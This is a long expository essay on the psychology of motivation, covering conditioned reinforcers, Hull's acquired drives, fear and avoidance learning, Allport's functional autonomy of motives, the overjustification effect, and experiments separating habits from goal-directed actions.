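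A signal for food can also excite an animal's reward system before the food arrives, whether or not the animal wants the signal for its own sake. An immediate response to a voucher is therefore compatible with both theories.

In 2009 Bernd Weber and colleagues separated the amount of money from what it buys by scanning people who won prizes under two sets of prices. In one condition they won more money, but prices were proportionally higher, so they could buy exactly the same things. Part of the prefrontal cortex that responds to rewards was more active when the sums were larger. People who showed this brain response more strongly also tended to show more money illusion when they judged economic transactions. So the amount itself seems to affect how the brain values a prize, perhaps because people care about the number, or because they are used to larger sums buying more and don't fully correct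 for the prices.

The same ambiguity affects the most direct behavioural evidence. In 2003 Christopher Hsee and colleagues offered people a choice between a shorter task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. For some participants they added points, which were useless except for getting the ice cream, and gave more points for the longer task. More people chose the longer task when it earned more points, even though most preferred vanilla. Like the pigeons that chose a reliable signal and got less food, these people gave up something they wanted for a token that didn't make up for it. But they chose only once, and may have assumed that more points meant a better reward. Making the same choice after eating both flavours and seeing that the points had no other use would be much stronger evidence that they wanted the points.

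Tokens have had plenty of opportunity to become valued for their own sake, but the evidence that this happens is weaker for tokens than for simple food cues. Rats worked for a cue even after its food had made them ill, whereas chimpanzees and pigeons mostly earned the tokens that bought what they currently lacked. This difference may be partly due to the tests, because the rats chose between a food cue and a control cue, while the chimpanzees and pigeons could usually choose a more useful token instead. If a chimpanzee that had eaten all the grapes it wanted still lifted a heavy handle for white chips but not for brass ones, that would be better evidence than any token experiment has provided so far.

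## Acquired drives, from Hull's theory to learned fear

Animals work to get tokens and food cues, but they also work to escape things they have learned to fear. In the 1940s and 1950s, many psychologists thought escape was the better model for human motives. On their account, a man may work for money to relieve the anxiety he feels without it. They called this learned anxiety an acquired drive, taking the idea of drive from Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943).

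### Need, drive and habit

In Hull's theory, drives such as hunger come from biological needs, but a need doesn't always produce a drive. Someone in a room with a carbon monoxide leak needs fresh air but can't detect the gas, so the need doesn't move them to leave. In *Neal E. Miller*, Coons (2014) explains that this problem led Neal Miller and Hobart Mowrer, two of Hull's younger colleagues, to restate Hull's early ideas in terms of needs the animal can detect.

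Drive has two jobs in the theory. One is to energize responses that the animal has already learned:

E = D × H

H is habit strength, which grows as a response is reinforced in a given situation. D is the animal's total drive, and E is the resulting tendency to respond. If a rat's lever habit has a strength of 0.8 and its drive is 0.5, the tendency is 0.4. Doubling the drive doubles the tendency, and a rat with no drive won't press at all, however well it has learned to. As Young and Brown explain in *Drives*, D is nonspecific. Hunger, thirst and pain all add to the same total, so thirst should make a rat press harder for food. The sensations particular to each need, which Hull called drive stimuli, steer the animal towards food or water.

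Hull also used drive to explain reinforcement. A response grows stronger when drive falls soon after it, so food reinforces lever pressing because it reduces hunger.

An acquired drive is a learned source of drive (D). Young and Brown give three tests for a drive: it energizes behaviour in general, its end reinforces the response that came before, and its onset punishes the response that came before. With a conditioned reinforcer, the reinforcing and punishing effects are reversed. Rats press a lever to turn on a cue for food, but they press to turn off a buzzer that has preceded shock. Mill's miser may be attracted to money as a conditioned reinforcer, or being without money may arouse an acquired drive in him. In the second case, he wants money because it ends his anxiety, so money is still a means to an end.

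### Miller's wheel

Mowrer argued in 1939 that fear is an acquired drive, and Miller tested this with rats in an experiment published in 1948. His box had a white compartment and a black one, with a door between them. He shocked the rats in the white compartment until they learned to run quickly through the open door into the black one. He then put them back in the white compartment with the door closed and the shock off. They defecated and showed other signs of fear. Turning a small wheel beside the door opened it, and rats that happened to turn the wheel got out. On later trials they soon learned to turn it, still without any shock. *Test for a learned drinking response* (West, 1975) adds that only half the rats learned to do this, because the others froze or crouched. When Miller disconnected the wheel and let a lever open the door instead, the successful rats stopped turning the wheel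 and learned to press the lever.

As in other new-response tests, the original reinforcer can't explain the result, because turning the wheel had never ended a shock. Miller concluded that a fall in fear had reinforced wheel-turning. But he inferred this fall rather than measuring it, and West makes the same criticism of the experiments that followed. The black compartment might instead have attracted the rats because the shocks had always stopped there.

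The rats that froze are a problem for Hull's theory. If fear adds to a general drive, a frightened rat should perform any learned behavior more vigorously. Fear does make animals startle more at a sudden noise, but it also makes rats almost stop pressing a lever for food. Young and Brown admit that the drop in pressing doesn't seem to fit the idea of fear as a drive, and suggest that the onset of fear may punish the pressing.

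Miller's choice of colours causes another problem. Rats prefer dark places to bright ones, as Krypotos, Effting and colleagues note in *Avoidance learning* (2015), so his rats had some reason to leave the white compartment anyway. Guthrie, Blaes and Brown (1975), in *Fear conditioning and extinction as a function of escape*, trained one group of rats to escape from white to black, as Miller had, and another from black to white. The two groups behaved alike before the shocks and learned equally well. Once the shocks stopped, the rats that fled to the black side ran faster and took nearly twice as many trials to stop running. Miller drew his conclusion from trials without shock, where the preference for darkness made a difference. That preference probably doesn't explain all of the running, since the other rats also took some time to stop running from black to white.

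### Avoidance that outlasts fear

Early critics thought that learned fears faded too quickly to explain lasting human motives. Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne answered them with experiments on dogs, published in 1953 and 1954. In each trial, the lights over the dog's compartment went out and a gate rose. Ten seconds later the dog got a very strong shock unless it had already jumped over a barrier to the other side. The dogs soon learned to jump in time, and they kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the experimenters turned off the shock for good.

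Solomon and Wynne gave two explanations. The first, which they called anxiety conservation, is that a dog that jumps at once leaves before it has time to become afraid. Its fear doesn't extinguish because it isn't aroused, so it can return to drive the jumping if the dog slows down. The second, partial irreversibility, is that fear of such a severe shock may never extinguish completely.

A simpler explanation is that a dog that always jumps never finds out that the shock has been turned off. Solomon and his colleagues could extinguish the jumping under some conditions by blocking the way with a sheet of glass, which kept the dog where it could learn that no shock was coming.

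Avoidance doesn't always last so long. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that saw a light about ten seconds before a shock they couldn't avoid. The experimenters then switched off the shock and, for the first time, let the animals jump a barrier. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, although jumping had never prevented a shock. They kept jumping early for many trials, but after 270 they were staying put past the time when the shock used to come.

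Mowrer's explanation of avoidance became known as two-factor theory. A warning signal comes to arouse fear through classical conditioning. The animal then learns whatever response ends the signal, because ending it reduces the fear. If this is right, a rat that has lost its fear of the signal should stop making the response.

Kamin, Brimer and Black tested this in 1963, in an experiment described in Oleson and Cheer's *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (2013). Rats first learned to work for food in one box. In another box they learned to avoid a shock when a sound came on, and different groups stopped after 1, 3, 9 or 27 successful trials. The experimenters then played the sound while the rats were working for food. Frightened rats stop working, so the size of the interruption measured their fear. The sound caused less interruption in the rats with 27 trials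 than in those with less training, even though the extra practice had, if anything, strengthened their avoidance. Solomon had noticed that his own animals also seemed to relax during the signal as training went on.

But fear can weaken without disappearing. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people went back to an easy avoidance response after extinction had reduced their fear, but they still rated the danger signal as more dangerous than a safe one, and their skin still reacted more to it. A little fear may be enough when avoiding is this easy. Practice at avoiding doesn't always leave an animal calmer, either. In one experiment in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats that had learned to avoid shock were at first more disturbed by the signal than yoked rats, whose shocks depended on what the avoiders did,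 but by the second day of extinction the avoiders were less disturbed.

Defenders of two-factor theory can also say that such measures miss the relevant fear. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* reports the reply that fear is a central state or an expectation and need not show in the body. This answers the objection but weakens the case for a drive, because if an animal calmly expects a shock for staying where it is, that expectation is enough to explain why it leaves. Nothing that happens after a successful jump contradicts the expectation, so the jumping can continue indefinitely.

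Oleson and Cheer think that a warning signal at first means danger to a rat and later means that safety is coming, so that a practised rat works for safety much as it would work for food. They base this on an experiment in which a light gave rats two seconds to press a lever and prevent a shock. A press also started a 20-second safe period marked by a tone. When the light came on, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose on trials in which the rat went on to avoid the shock, and fell on trials in which it didn't. It also rose during the safe period. They concede that the dopamine may be a by-product of the avoidance, not a cause, and suggest that the response may turn into a habit.

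On any of these accounts, avoidance can continue after the fear that first produced it has gone. But it would also have lost its purpose only if it had become a habit. A rat that jumps because it expects a shock, or because it wants to reach safety, is still using the jump as a means to an end.

### Trying to condition hunger and thirst

If a rat can learn to be afraid in a harmless place, it might also learn to be hungry in one. Calvin, Bicknell and Sperling seemed to show this in a 1953 experiment, which Kendig and Corbit describe in *Cue-potentiated feeding in rodents*. Calvin's team put rats in a striped box with no food in it for half an hour a day, one group after 22 hours without eating and the other after only one. When both groups were later fed in the box after the same period without food, the rats that had been hungrier there ate more. Two other teams failed to repeat the result.

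Myers and Miller (1954) stayed closer to the fear experiment by using the same box. According to West, the experimenters gave hungry rats 0, 10, 30 or 70 trials of running from the white compartment to the black one for food. They then let the rats eat their fill, put them back in the white compartment and made them press a bar to open the door. If the compartment had come to arouse hunger, the rats with the most training should have learned fastest. All the groups learned equally fast, including the one with no training, and Myers and Miller concluded that the rats just wanted to explore. This result is also a reason for caution about Miller's fear experiment, because a rat may want to open a door even when nothing has frightened it.

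In 1970 Cravens and Renner reviewed attempts to condition hunger and thirst and found little convincing evidence that anyone had succeeded. Four years later another reviewer, D'Amato, was "leadened with despair".

The best results came from experiments on thirst. In an unpublished experiment by Solomon and Swanson, rats spent 23 hours a day without water in one cage, drank for half an hour in a second, and then spent half an hour without water in a third. After ten days, rats tested just after their daily drink drank more in the first cage than in the third. Others replicated the finding, but Mowrer explained it as a fear of being thirsty, which would make it another example of learned fear.

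In 1970 Martin Seligman and colleagues brought on thirst much faster, by injecting rats with a strong salt solution and a local anaesthetic. The rats later drank more in the cage where this had happened, and still did so after 55 daily tests. However, rats injected with the anaesthetic in a weaker salt solution also drank more than expected, so some of the effect may have come from distress. In West's own experiment, rats that weren't thirsty sometimes drank more when exposed to a cue that had accompanied the build-up of thirst, but not when exposed to one that had accompanied only severe thirst. The first cue didn't increase the total they drank over two hours.

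Fear may be easier to condition partly because a shock starts suddenly, so an animal can learn what comes just before it, whereas hunger builds up over hours with no obvious moment for a cue to predict. Seligman's results with rapid thirst fit this explanation. Another possible reason is that fear is an emotional reaction, and such reactions are easy to condition and slow to extinguish if the original event was bad enough. Hunger may not be bad enough, since rats in one set of experiments showed no sign of disliking boxes in which they had repeatedly been very hungry.

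Harvey Weingarten made a more basic objection. A rat kept in a box without food also has no chance to mate there, yet nobody expects the box to make it want to copulate. It is therefore unclear why the box should make it want to eat.

### Eating without hunger

Pairing a cue with food makes it trigger eating much more effectively than pairing it with hunger. In a study published in 1983, Weingarten gave hungry rats six liquid meals a day, each during the last 30 seconds of a four-and-a-half-minute light and buzzer. After 11 days he gave them a bottle of the same food to drink from whenever they liked. For the next three weeks, when the light and buzzer came on, they still went to the food cup within about five seconds and ate what was there. In a second experiment, a single signalled meal supplied about 20% of the day's food, but the rats ate less at other times and their total intake didn't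 change.

This effect is called cue-potentiated feeding. Kendig and Corbit report that it occurs in several species but is often small and depends on details of the procedure. In a 1980 experiment by Lovibond, for example, a food cue made rats eat 13% more than they did with no cue.

A cue that has come before food can make an animal eat when it has no need to. This revives part of the idea of an acquired appetite, but the cue isn't an acquired drive in Hull's sense. Because food reduces hunger, on a drive-reduction view the cue might be expected to reduce hunger too. Calvin and colleagues tested this by feeding rats in their striped box, and the rats ate more there. A food cue also fails the other tests for a drive. Animals work to turn it on, whereas the onset of a drive should punish them.

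### Harlow's artificial mothers

Many psychologists explained an infant's love for its mother as an acquired drive. They thought the infant learns to want her because she is there whenever milk relieves its hunger. In the 1950s Harry Harlow separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each of them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. For half the infants, only the wire mother gave milk. If feeding were the source of attachment, these infants should have grown attached to the wire mother. They went to it to drink, but they spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother and ran to it when frightened.

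Harlow concluded that comfortable contact matters more than food. Food had some effect, because infants with two cloth mothers at first preferred the one that gave milk. The attachment could still have been learned, if soft contact is a primary reinforcer and the monkeys came to value a particular mother because she provided it. But an account based only on feeding can't explain why they preferred the mother that didn't feed them.

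### From drive to incentive

The idea of a general drive had other problems too. If D multiplies every habit, hunger should energize whatever the animal has learned to do in a situation. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, hunger instead favours behaviour that suits the need, and it affects lever pressing only if the animal has had a chance to learn what the food is worth when hungry. Animals also tend to eat and drink before they run short, which is hard to explain if a need has to arise first.

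Drive reduction had similar problems as an account of reward. In 1952 Miller and Kessen showed that hungry rats learned the correct turn in a maze when food was delivered by a tube straight into the stomach. This supported the theory, but as Coons points out, it didn't rule out taste and swallowing as rewards in their own right. Then James Olds found that rats would press a bar over and over for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, though the stimulation reduced no obvious need. A hungry rat on its way to food would even stop where it had received the stimulation.

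Psychologists largely replaced drive with incentive, the motivating effect of an expected reward, which Hull had already added to his theory. He and his student Kenneth Spence thought that a place where an animal has eaten comes to trigger small parts of eating, such as salivating and chewing, and that these energize the animal on its way to the food. Experimenters struggled to confirm that these responses motivated the animal, so later theorists referred to learned expectations and motivational states instead. They still counted fear among these learned motivators.

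There was much less evidence for the supposed drives for money, power and artistic success. Young and Brown describe a growing suspicion that these drives were unnecessary. On this view, an artist has learned to paint because people rewarded the artist for it, and has no acquired drive to paint.

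## Allport's functional autonomy of motives

An artist who learned to paint for praise may keep painting after praise no longer matters to them. Gordon Allport thought the wish to paint could have become functionally autonomous of the motive that started it, so the painting might not serve any other need. Hull's followers would look for a need that it still serves.

### Woodworth's mechanisms and drives

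Robert Woodworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, had put forward much the same idea in *Dynamic Psychology* (1918). He called a way of doing something a mechanism, and whatever sets it going a drive. An experienced typist, for example, has a mechanism for typing each familiar word as a single unit. Woodworth argued that a mechanism can itself become a drive. A man may go into business purely to make money, but as he masters its problems he becomes interested in the business for its own sake. People start moving a heavy stone for some practical reason, but they soon treat the job as a contest with the stone.

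This happens only when the activity is hard enough to challenge the person but still offers a prospect of success, and when the skill is effective but not yet entirely automatic. A businessman whose work has become pure routine can therefore lose interest in it.

Woodworth explained this by saying that people are interested in overcoming difficulties. A critic might say that the chess player then has only one old motive, a liking for challenges, and that chess is a means of satisfying it. Woodworth denied that people have any such general reservoir of motivation. He held that chess players and golfers want their own particular game and acquired that interest while learning it. But someone who only wanted a challenge would also choose a game they knew how to play, so a specific interest can still depend on an older motive.

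### Allport's argument

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned this idea into a theory of adult personality. He was arguing against Freud and against the psychologist William McDougall, who traced every adult interest to a few inborn impulses. On McDougall's account, as Allport describes it, the enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac, the kindly old philanthropist and the mother of a large family all get their energy from the parental instinct. Allport's case against such theories goes roughly like this:

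1. Adults want an enormous variety of things, and the theorists who reduce these to a few basic motives can't agree on the list.
2. Every adult motive started somewhere, probably in the bodily tensions of infancy, and many activities that adults now enjoy were at first only means to something else.
3. The original motive can disappear while the person carries on with the activity, sometimes more eagerly than before.
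4. A motive that no longer exists can't move anyone, so whatever moves people must be at work now.
5. The activity must therefore have become a motive in its own right. Its tie to the original motive is only historical, as modern Athens continues the ancient city but doesn't run on its energy.

Even if a vanished motive can't move anyone, the activity it started may not be autonomous, because a different motive may have replaced the first. Allport also compared a mature motive to a tree that no longer draws on its seed. But the tree still needs water and light, and an activity that outlives its original reward may likewise depend on another one.

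### How good the examples are

Allport's ex-sailor first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, yet he longs for the sea more than ever. He clearly doesn't want the wages, but going to sea probably gave him other things from the start, such as excitement and company, and he may miss those.

The miser learned thrift when he was poor and becomes more miserly after he escapes poverty. His saving may still have a hidden reinforcer, a reward that an observer overlooks, such as relief from anxiety about money. Allport's musician, who first practised because a rebuke stung him, may be getting intermittent reinforcement. He no longer needs to prove anything, but occasional applause could keep him playing for years.

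The craftsman is a better example. He can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on good work and shoddy work would pay better. His original motives would now favour lower standards, so they can't explain why he keeps his standards high.

McDougall, though he opposed Allport's principle, gives a reason to doubt that the craftsman works for the pride he feels afterwards, as a critic might claim. He points out in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* that revenge is sweet only to someone who wants it, and that fame pleases only someone who desires it. By the same reasoning, good work makes the craftsman proud only if he already cares about it. Shame is a stronger rival explanation, since a master's scoldings may have left him uneasy about bad work. Even so, this example comes closest of Allport's everyday examples to showing autonomy.

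Allport's last everyday example is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law and the neighbours. She comes to love him and stands by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings. Her first motives have certainly gone, but looking after a baby may have aroused an inborn attachment that was slow to appear. In that case, her love didn't grow out of those motives.

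The animal evidence is less open to guesses about what the subject secretly wants, but it has other problems. Allport cites a 1917 study in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often still performed it when full. As in devaluation tests, the full rats may have been acting from habit, or may not have known that the food was now worth less to them. In another experiment, rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal kept using it "for a time" after they had learned a short, easy one. Their eventual switch suggests that a better habit was replacing an old one.

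In a study published in 1929, W. C. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. He repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the start of the experiment, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Here the original cause does seem to have gone. However, the ears may still have itched without visible damage, and scratching can itself make skin itch. Even if they didn't itch, the scratching might have been a habit. To show that the rats had come to want to scratch, Olson would have had to stop them from scratching and see whether they would learn something new to get the chance to scratch.

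Some of Allport's other evidence doesn't involve acquired motives. He mentions a mollusc that burrows and reappears with the tides and keeps up this rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides, which an internal clock would explain. He also reports that factory workers kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew special incentives. They may have learned a quicker method or worried about their jobs, and Ayllon and Azrin's patients worked less when they no longer had to earn their tokens. The lifelong phobias he cites, which can follow a single frightening experience, may last because people avoid what they fear and, like Solomon and Wynne's dogs, never find out that the danger has gone.

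### McDougall's objection and Allport's reply

McDougall thought a skill is only machinery, which lies idle until some impulse puts it to use. If every ability were also a motive, he argued, anyone who could recite the alphabet or solve quadratic equations would tend to do so. People have thousands of abilities, so something else must determine which few they use at any moment. A man may forget about nursery rhymes for decades and then recite them again when he has children. McDougall took this to mean that the motive comes from the man's interest in his children and not from the rhymes.

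Allport describes the objection that, if motives are functionally autonomous, skills should become stronger motives the more perfectly people master them. Yet adults walk, talk and dress for other reasons, not because those skills drive them to.

Allport accepted this as a good objection to Woodworth's slogan that mechanisms may become drives. He replied that only skills that are still developing have driving power. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner driver is eager to drive, but once the skill is automatic it only serves other motives. Art, science and love can hold people's interest for life because nobody ever perfects them. Allport presented this as a correction, but Woodworth's *Dynamic Psychology* had already excluded mechanisms that have become entirely automatic.

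The reply rests on a general view of motives as unresolved tensions that push people towards completion. Allport's evidence was that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones and return to them even when others try to prevent it. A 2025 meta-analysis by Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier found that people tend to resume interrupted tasks, but found no general memory advantage for them.

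The reply answers McDougall but weakens the theory considerably. Neither the rats' scratching nor longing for the sea is a skill still being perfected. If only unfinished skills supply their own motive, these examples need another explanation, although Allport had offered them as evidence for the principle. He could say that the miser's pursuit is unfinished because he never has enough money, but then almost anything a person still wants would count as unfinished.

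That makes the reply hard to test. If a pianist still loves playing after forty years, Allport can say her technique isn't perfect yet, and if she loses interest, he can say it has become automatic. He would need to measure mastery separately from interest, for example by checking whether people tire of a game around when they stop improving. Even then there would be exceptions, since Allport concedes in a footnote that some people seem to like walking or talking for its own sake.

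The reply also brings back something like the general motive that Allport wanted to avoid. If unfinished tasks make people uneasy, they may practise the piano to relieve the unease, and practising would then be one of many means to the same end.

### The 1961 version and its critics

Allport revised the theory in *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961). Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote its definition, under which a motive is functionally autonomous if its tensions differ in kind from those it developed from. A banker who once sailed for wages and now sails for love of the sea meets this definition, because the two motives are of different kinds. The definition doesn't require the new motive to be free of all current rewards, so it is easier to satisfy than the 1937 examples suggest.

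Allport now distinguished two kinds of autonomy. In perseverative autonomy, an activity started by one motive sustains itself, at least for a time. Allport's examples include addictions, familiar routines and the experiments on rats. A textbook outline from McGraw Hill describes perseverative autonomy as behaviour that continues without reinforcement. By that definition, addiction is a poor example, because the drug is still a powerful reinforcer.

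Propriate autonomy takes its name from the proprium, Allport's word for the core of a person's self. It covers interests and values that help determine what a person notices, remembers and thinks about, and that together make up a way of life. Allport considered it by far the more important kind. In 1937 he had cited experiments in which people with strong artistic interests responded faster to art-related words and remembered more of the art news in a newspaper. These findings show that an established interest affects what people attend to, but not that it has become independent of whatever produced it.

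He also listed things that are not functionally autonomous, including drives, reflexes, habits and some neuroses. This narrowed the theory considerably, because in 1937 he had used stubborn tics, phobias and anxieties as evidence, arguing that they had become independent motives. He admitted that one can't always tell whether a motive still depends on a drive or a childhood fixation, and that many motives may be only partly autonomous.

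The philosopher Peter Bertocci attacked the theory in 1940 because he thought it left unclear why some activities become motives while others don't. If any activity could become a motive in its own right, it was hard to see what would keep a personality from breaking up into unrelated pursuits, and Bertocci believed that lasting inborn urges were needed to hold it together. Allport replied the same year that it is more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless somebody proves that an instinct or a childhood fixation lies behind it. McDougall had put the burden of proof on the other side, saying that he couldn't prove that skills have no driving power but saw no reason to believe that they do. Neither Allport nor McDougall proposed an experiment to settle the matter.

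A related charge is that "functional autonomy" names a fact without explaining it. If we call the craftsman's standards autonomous, we mean that they have outlasted his need for money and praise, but we haven't explained how. Allport answered in 1961 that motives become autonomous because purposive striving is the essence of human nature. He largely conceded the charge by adding that nobody would understand the process clearly without knowing more about the nervous system. Mazur's rule for conditioned reinforcers at least predicts how strong a cue will be. Allport observes that a student who takes a course because it is compulsory may end up absorbed in the subject for life, but his theory gives little help in predicting which students will.

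### Working for food that is free

Animals sometimes work for food even when the same food is freely available, a behavior psychologists call contrafreeloading. In 1963 Glen Jensen trained rats to press a bar for pellets, then also gave them a dish of free pellets. Many kept pressing for part of their food, and the more rewarded presses a rat had made in training, the more of its food it tended to get by pressing. In 1969 Allen Neuringer reported that pigeons pecked a disk to get grain even though a cup of identical grain was in the chamber.

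These results seem to support Allport, because the rats kept pressing the bar when they no longer had to press it to eat. Jensen's finding about training also fits the idea that an animal's history can turn a means into an end. But the training could equally have produced a habit. The rats also still got a pellet for pressing, so the original reinforcer was never removed.

Earned food also differs from free food in that a press may produce a click and the sight of a falling pellet. In a 1977 review, S. R. Osborne attributed much of the effect to such changes. The rat may be working for the click, which is a conditioned reinforcer, and not because it likes pressing. Alternatively, animals may be monitoring a second source of food in case the first runs out. Ian Inglis and colleagues defended an explanation of this kind in a 1997 review. They reported that animals generally contrafreeload less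 when they are hungrier or when the work is harder, as expected if they are gathering information that they can do without when food is urgent.

The work may also have been enjoyable from the start. Killeen (2014), in *Pavlov + Skinner = Premack*, builds on the psychologist David Premack's view that the chance to do something reinforces behaviour. On this view, eating reinforces a rat's lever pressing, and the pellet just makes eating possible. Many activities are worth doing before they reach their end, which is why someone enjoying a detective story doesn't want to be told who did it.

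Killeen applies this to the whole sequence of searching, chasing, catching and eating. Cats play with their prey, and some animals hunt when they are full. Breeders have produced dogs that stop partway through the sequence and point at the prey. Evolution may have made hunting attractive to cats because it led to food in earlier generations, so a cat needn't have learned to enjoy it as a way of getting food. Allport's principle requires a motive to become independent of its original purpose within one animal's lifetime, so these cases don't support it.

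Killeen allows that practice can make a response "motivationally autonomous", but he means that the response has become a habit. This is a weaker claim than Allport's, because an animal can repeat a habit without wanting to.

### Rewards that turn an interest into a means

Allport believed that a skill learned for some outside reason often becomes an interest. Experiments on rewards have shown that the reverse can also happen. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, in nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some children agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest got nothing.

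One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during ordinary play and offered no reward. The children who had drawn to earn a certificate spent 8.6% of their time drawing, compared with 16.7% for those who had received nothing and 18.1% for those who had received a surprise certificate. Because the surprise certificate did no harm, the certificate itself can't have put the children off. Lepper and his colleagues called the effect overjustification. They thought that a child who draws to win a prize comes to see drawing as a way to get prizes, and so has less reason to draw when there are none. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed instead that rewards reduce interest when people feel controlled by them.

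Researchers then disagreed for years about how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and found no overall loss of intrinsic motivation, except when people expected and got a tangible reward just for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan objected that this analysis had mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people had little interest to lose. In 1999 they published a meta-analysis of 128 experiments and found that tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting tasks. The reduction was 0.40 standard deviations when people were rewarded just for taking part and 0.28 when the reward depended on how well they did. Praise increased the time by 0.33 standard deviations.

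Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 experiments that separated the two kinds of task. They too found that expected, tangible rewards reduced interest in enjoyable tasks when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance, but they still disputed that the harm was widespread. The two sides differ mainly over how often ordinary rewards produce the effect.

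This doesn't refute functional autonomy, because the children in Lepper's experiment liked drawing before anyone rewarded them for it, whereas Allport's student starts out with no interest in the subject. Cameron and her colleagues' results for dull tasks are closer to his case. Rewards increased the time people later spent on these tasks when they were free to choose. Perhaps the rewards kept people at the tasks long enough to become interested, as Allport would have expected. But most of these experiments tested people soon after the reward, when they might still have hoped for another, and spending a few extra minutes on a dull puzzle shows much less than a lifelong interest.

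## Habits and goal-directed actions

Jensen's rats may have kept pressing a lever out of habit, rather than because they had come to like pressing, when they could have had the pellets for free. Psychologists contrast habit with goal-directed action, which depends on the animal's belief that the action produces a certain outcome and on its current desire for that outcome. A rat whose lever pressing is goal-directed should therefore stop if it no longer believes that pressing brings pellets or no longer wants them.

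A habit does not depend on wanting the outcome or expecting the action to produce it. The situation triggers the response because reward has often followed that response there. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street, which people should ideally keep doing even when there is no traffic.

Devaluation tests whether the action depends on desire. To test whether it depends on belief, experimenters use contingency degradation. They still reward presses but also deliver food when the rat hasn't pressed, so pressing makes less difference to how much food the rat gets. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both changes.

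Behaviour can persist out of habit after its original reward is gone, but even a strong habit doesn't show that the person or animal wants anything. Someone who looks both ways on an empty road usually isn't hoping to see anything and doesn't enjoy looking. Conditioned reinforcers and autonomous motives are different. A rat will learn something new to turn on a light that has become a conditioned reinforcer, and Allport's craftsman wants to do good work, so he would look for other tools if he lost his own. A rat that has only a habit of pressing a lever has no reason to work for access to the lever or to look for a substitute when it is gone.

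A habit may still serve a more distant goal. Eder and Dignath imagine a man called Tom who has a beer every day after work. He no longer drinks it for the taste, but it is part of enjoying his evening, which he cares about. Devaluation experiments usually test only the immediate outcome, such as the taste of the beer.

### A hundred presses and five hundred

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food while a different food arrived for free. They then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. In extinction, rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food. All the rats had learned to dislike a food they used to get in that box, so the difference must have come from knowing which food the lever produced. This was a problem for the older view that food merely strengthens the connection between a situation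 and a response.

The following year Adams varied the amount of training. After devaluation, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as rats that still liked the food. The usual interpretation is that pressing begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with practice.

This arrangement would save effort. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a learner driver, who at first plans each manoeuvre but later changes gear without thinking. In reinforcement learning terms, the practised driver may be relying on a cached value instead of working out what each movement will achieve.

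### Schedules and choice

A rat that presses faster earns more food on a ratio schedule, where food depends on the number of presses, but little more on an interval schedule. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues found that devaluing the food reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training.

Dickinson argues that a rat learns what its pressing achieves by experiencing how the supply of food changes when it presses faster or slower. On an interval schedule the supply changes little with the rate of pressing, so the rat has little to notice. Long training may also limit this learning, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate and so rarely finds out what happens when it slows down.

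Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, also mention another explanation, which is that food on interval schedules is less certain and tends to come longer after the presses that earned it. They point out that, on either account, interval schedules may weaken the rat's knowledge of the outcome without doing much to strengthen the link between situation and response. The rat would then ignore devaluation, but it wouldn't be a good model of a person with an ingrained routine.

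Even long training doesn't make rats insensitive to devaluation if they have a choice. In the 1980s Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats extensively on two actions that produced different foods. When they devalued one food, the rats still cut back on the action that had produced it.

One possible reason is that a rat that always gets the same food stops keeping track of its flavour and remembers only that it is good. A later aversion to that flavour would then not affect pressing, whereas a second food would remind the rat that flavours differ. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested this by giving two groups of rats long training with the same two foods. One group earned both, on separate levers, while the other earned one and got the other for free. Only the rats that earned both foods responded to devaluation, so experience with two foods wasn't enough.

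Perhaps the rats paid less attention to the free food. An experiment with 42 children aged three and four avoided this problem by making them earn both rewards. The children touched butterfly pictures on a screen, and each of the two butterflies played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children could choose between the butterflies on every trial, and the rest saw one butterfly at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then bored the children with one cartoon by showing its three clips five times. In extinction, with both butterflies on the screen, the children who had been able to choose touched the butterfly for that cartoon less than the other one, while the rest touched both about equally (p = 0.044 for the difference between groups).

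Having a choice therefore seems to keep the outcome in participants' minds. But ten rewards for each response is very little practice, so the second group is unlikely to have formed strong habits. They may instead have learned less well which butterfly went with which cartoon.

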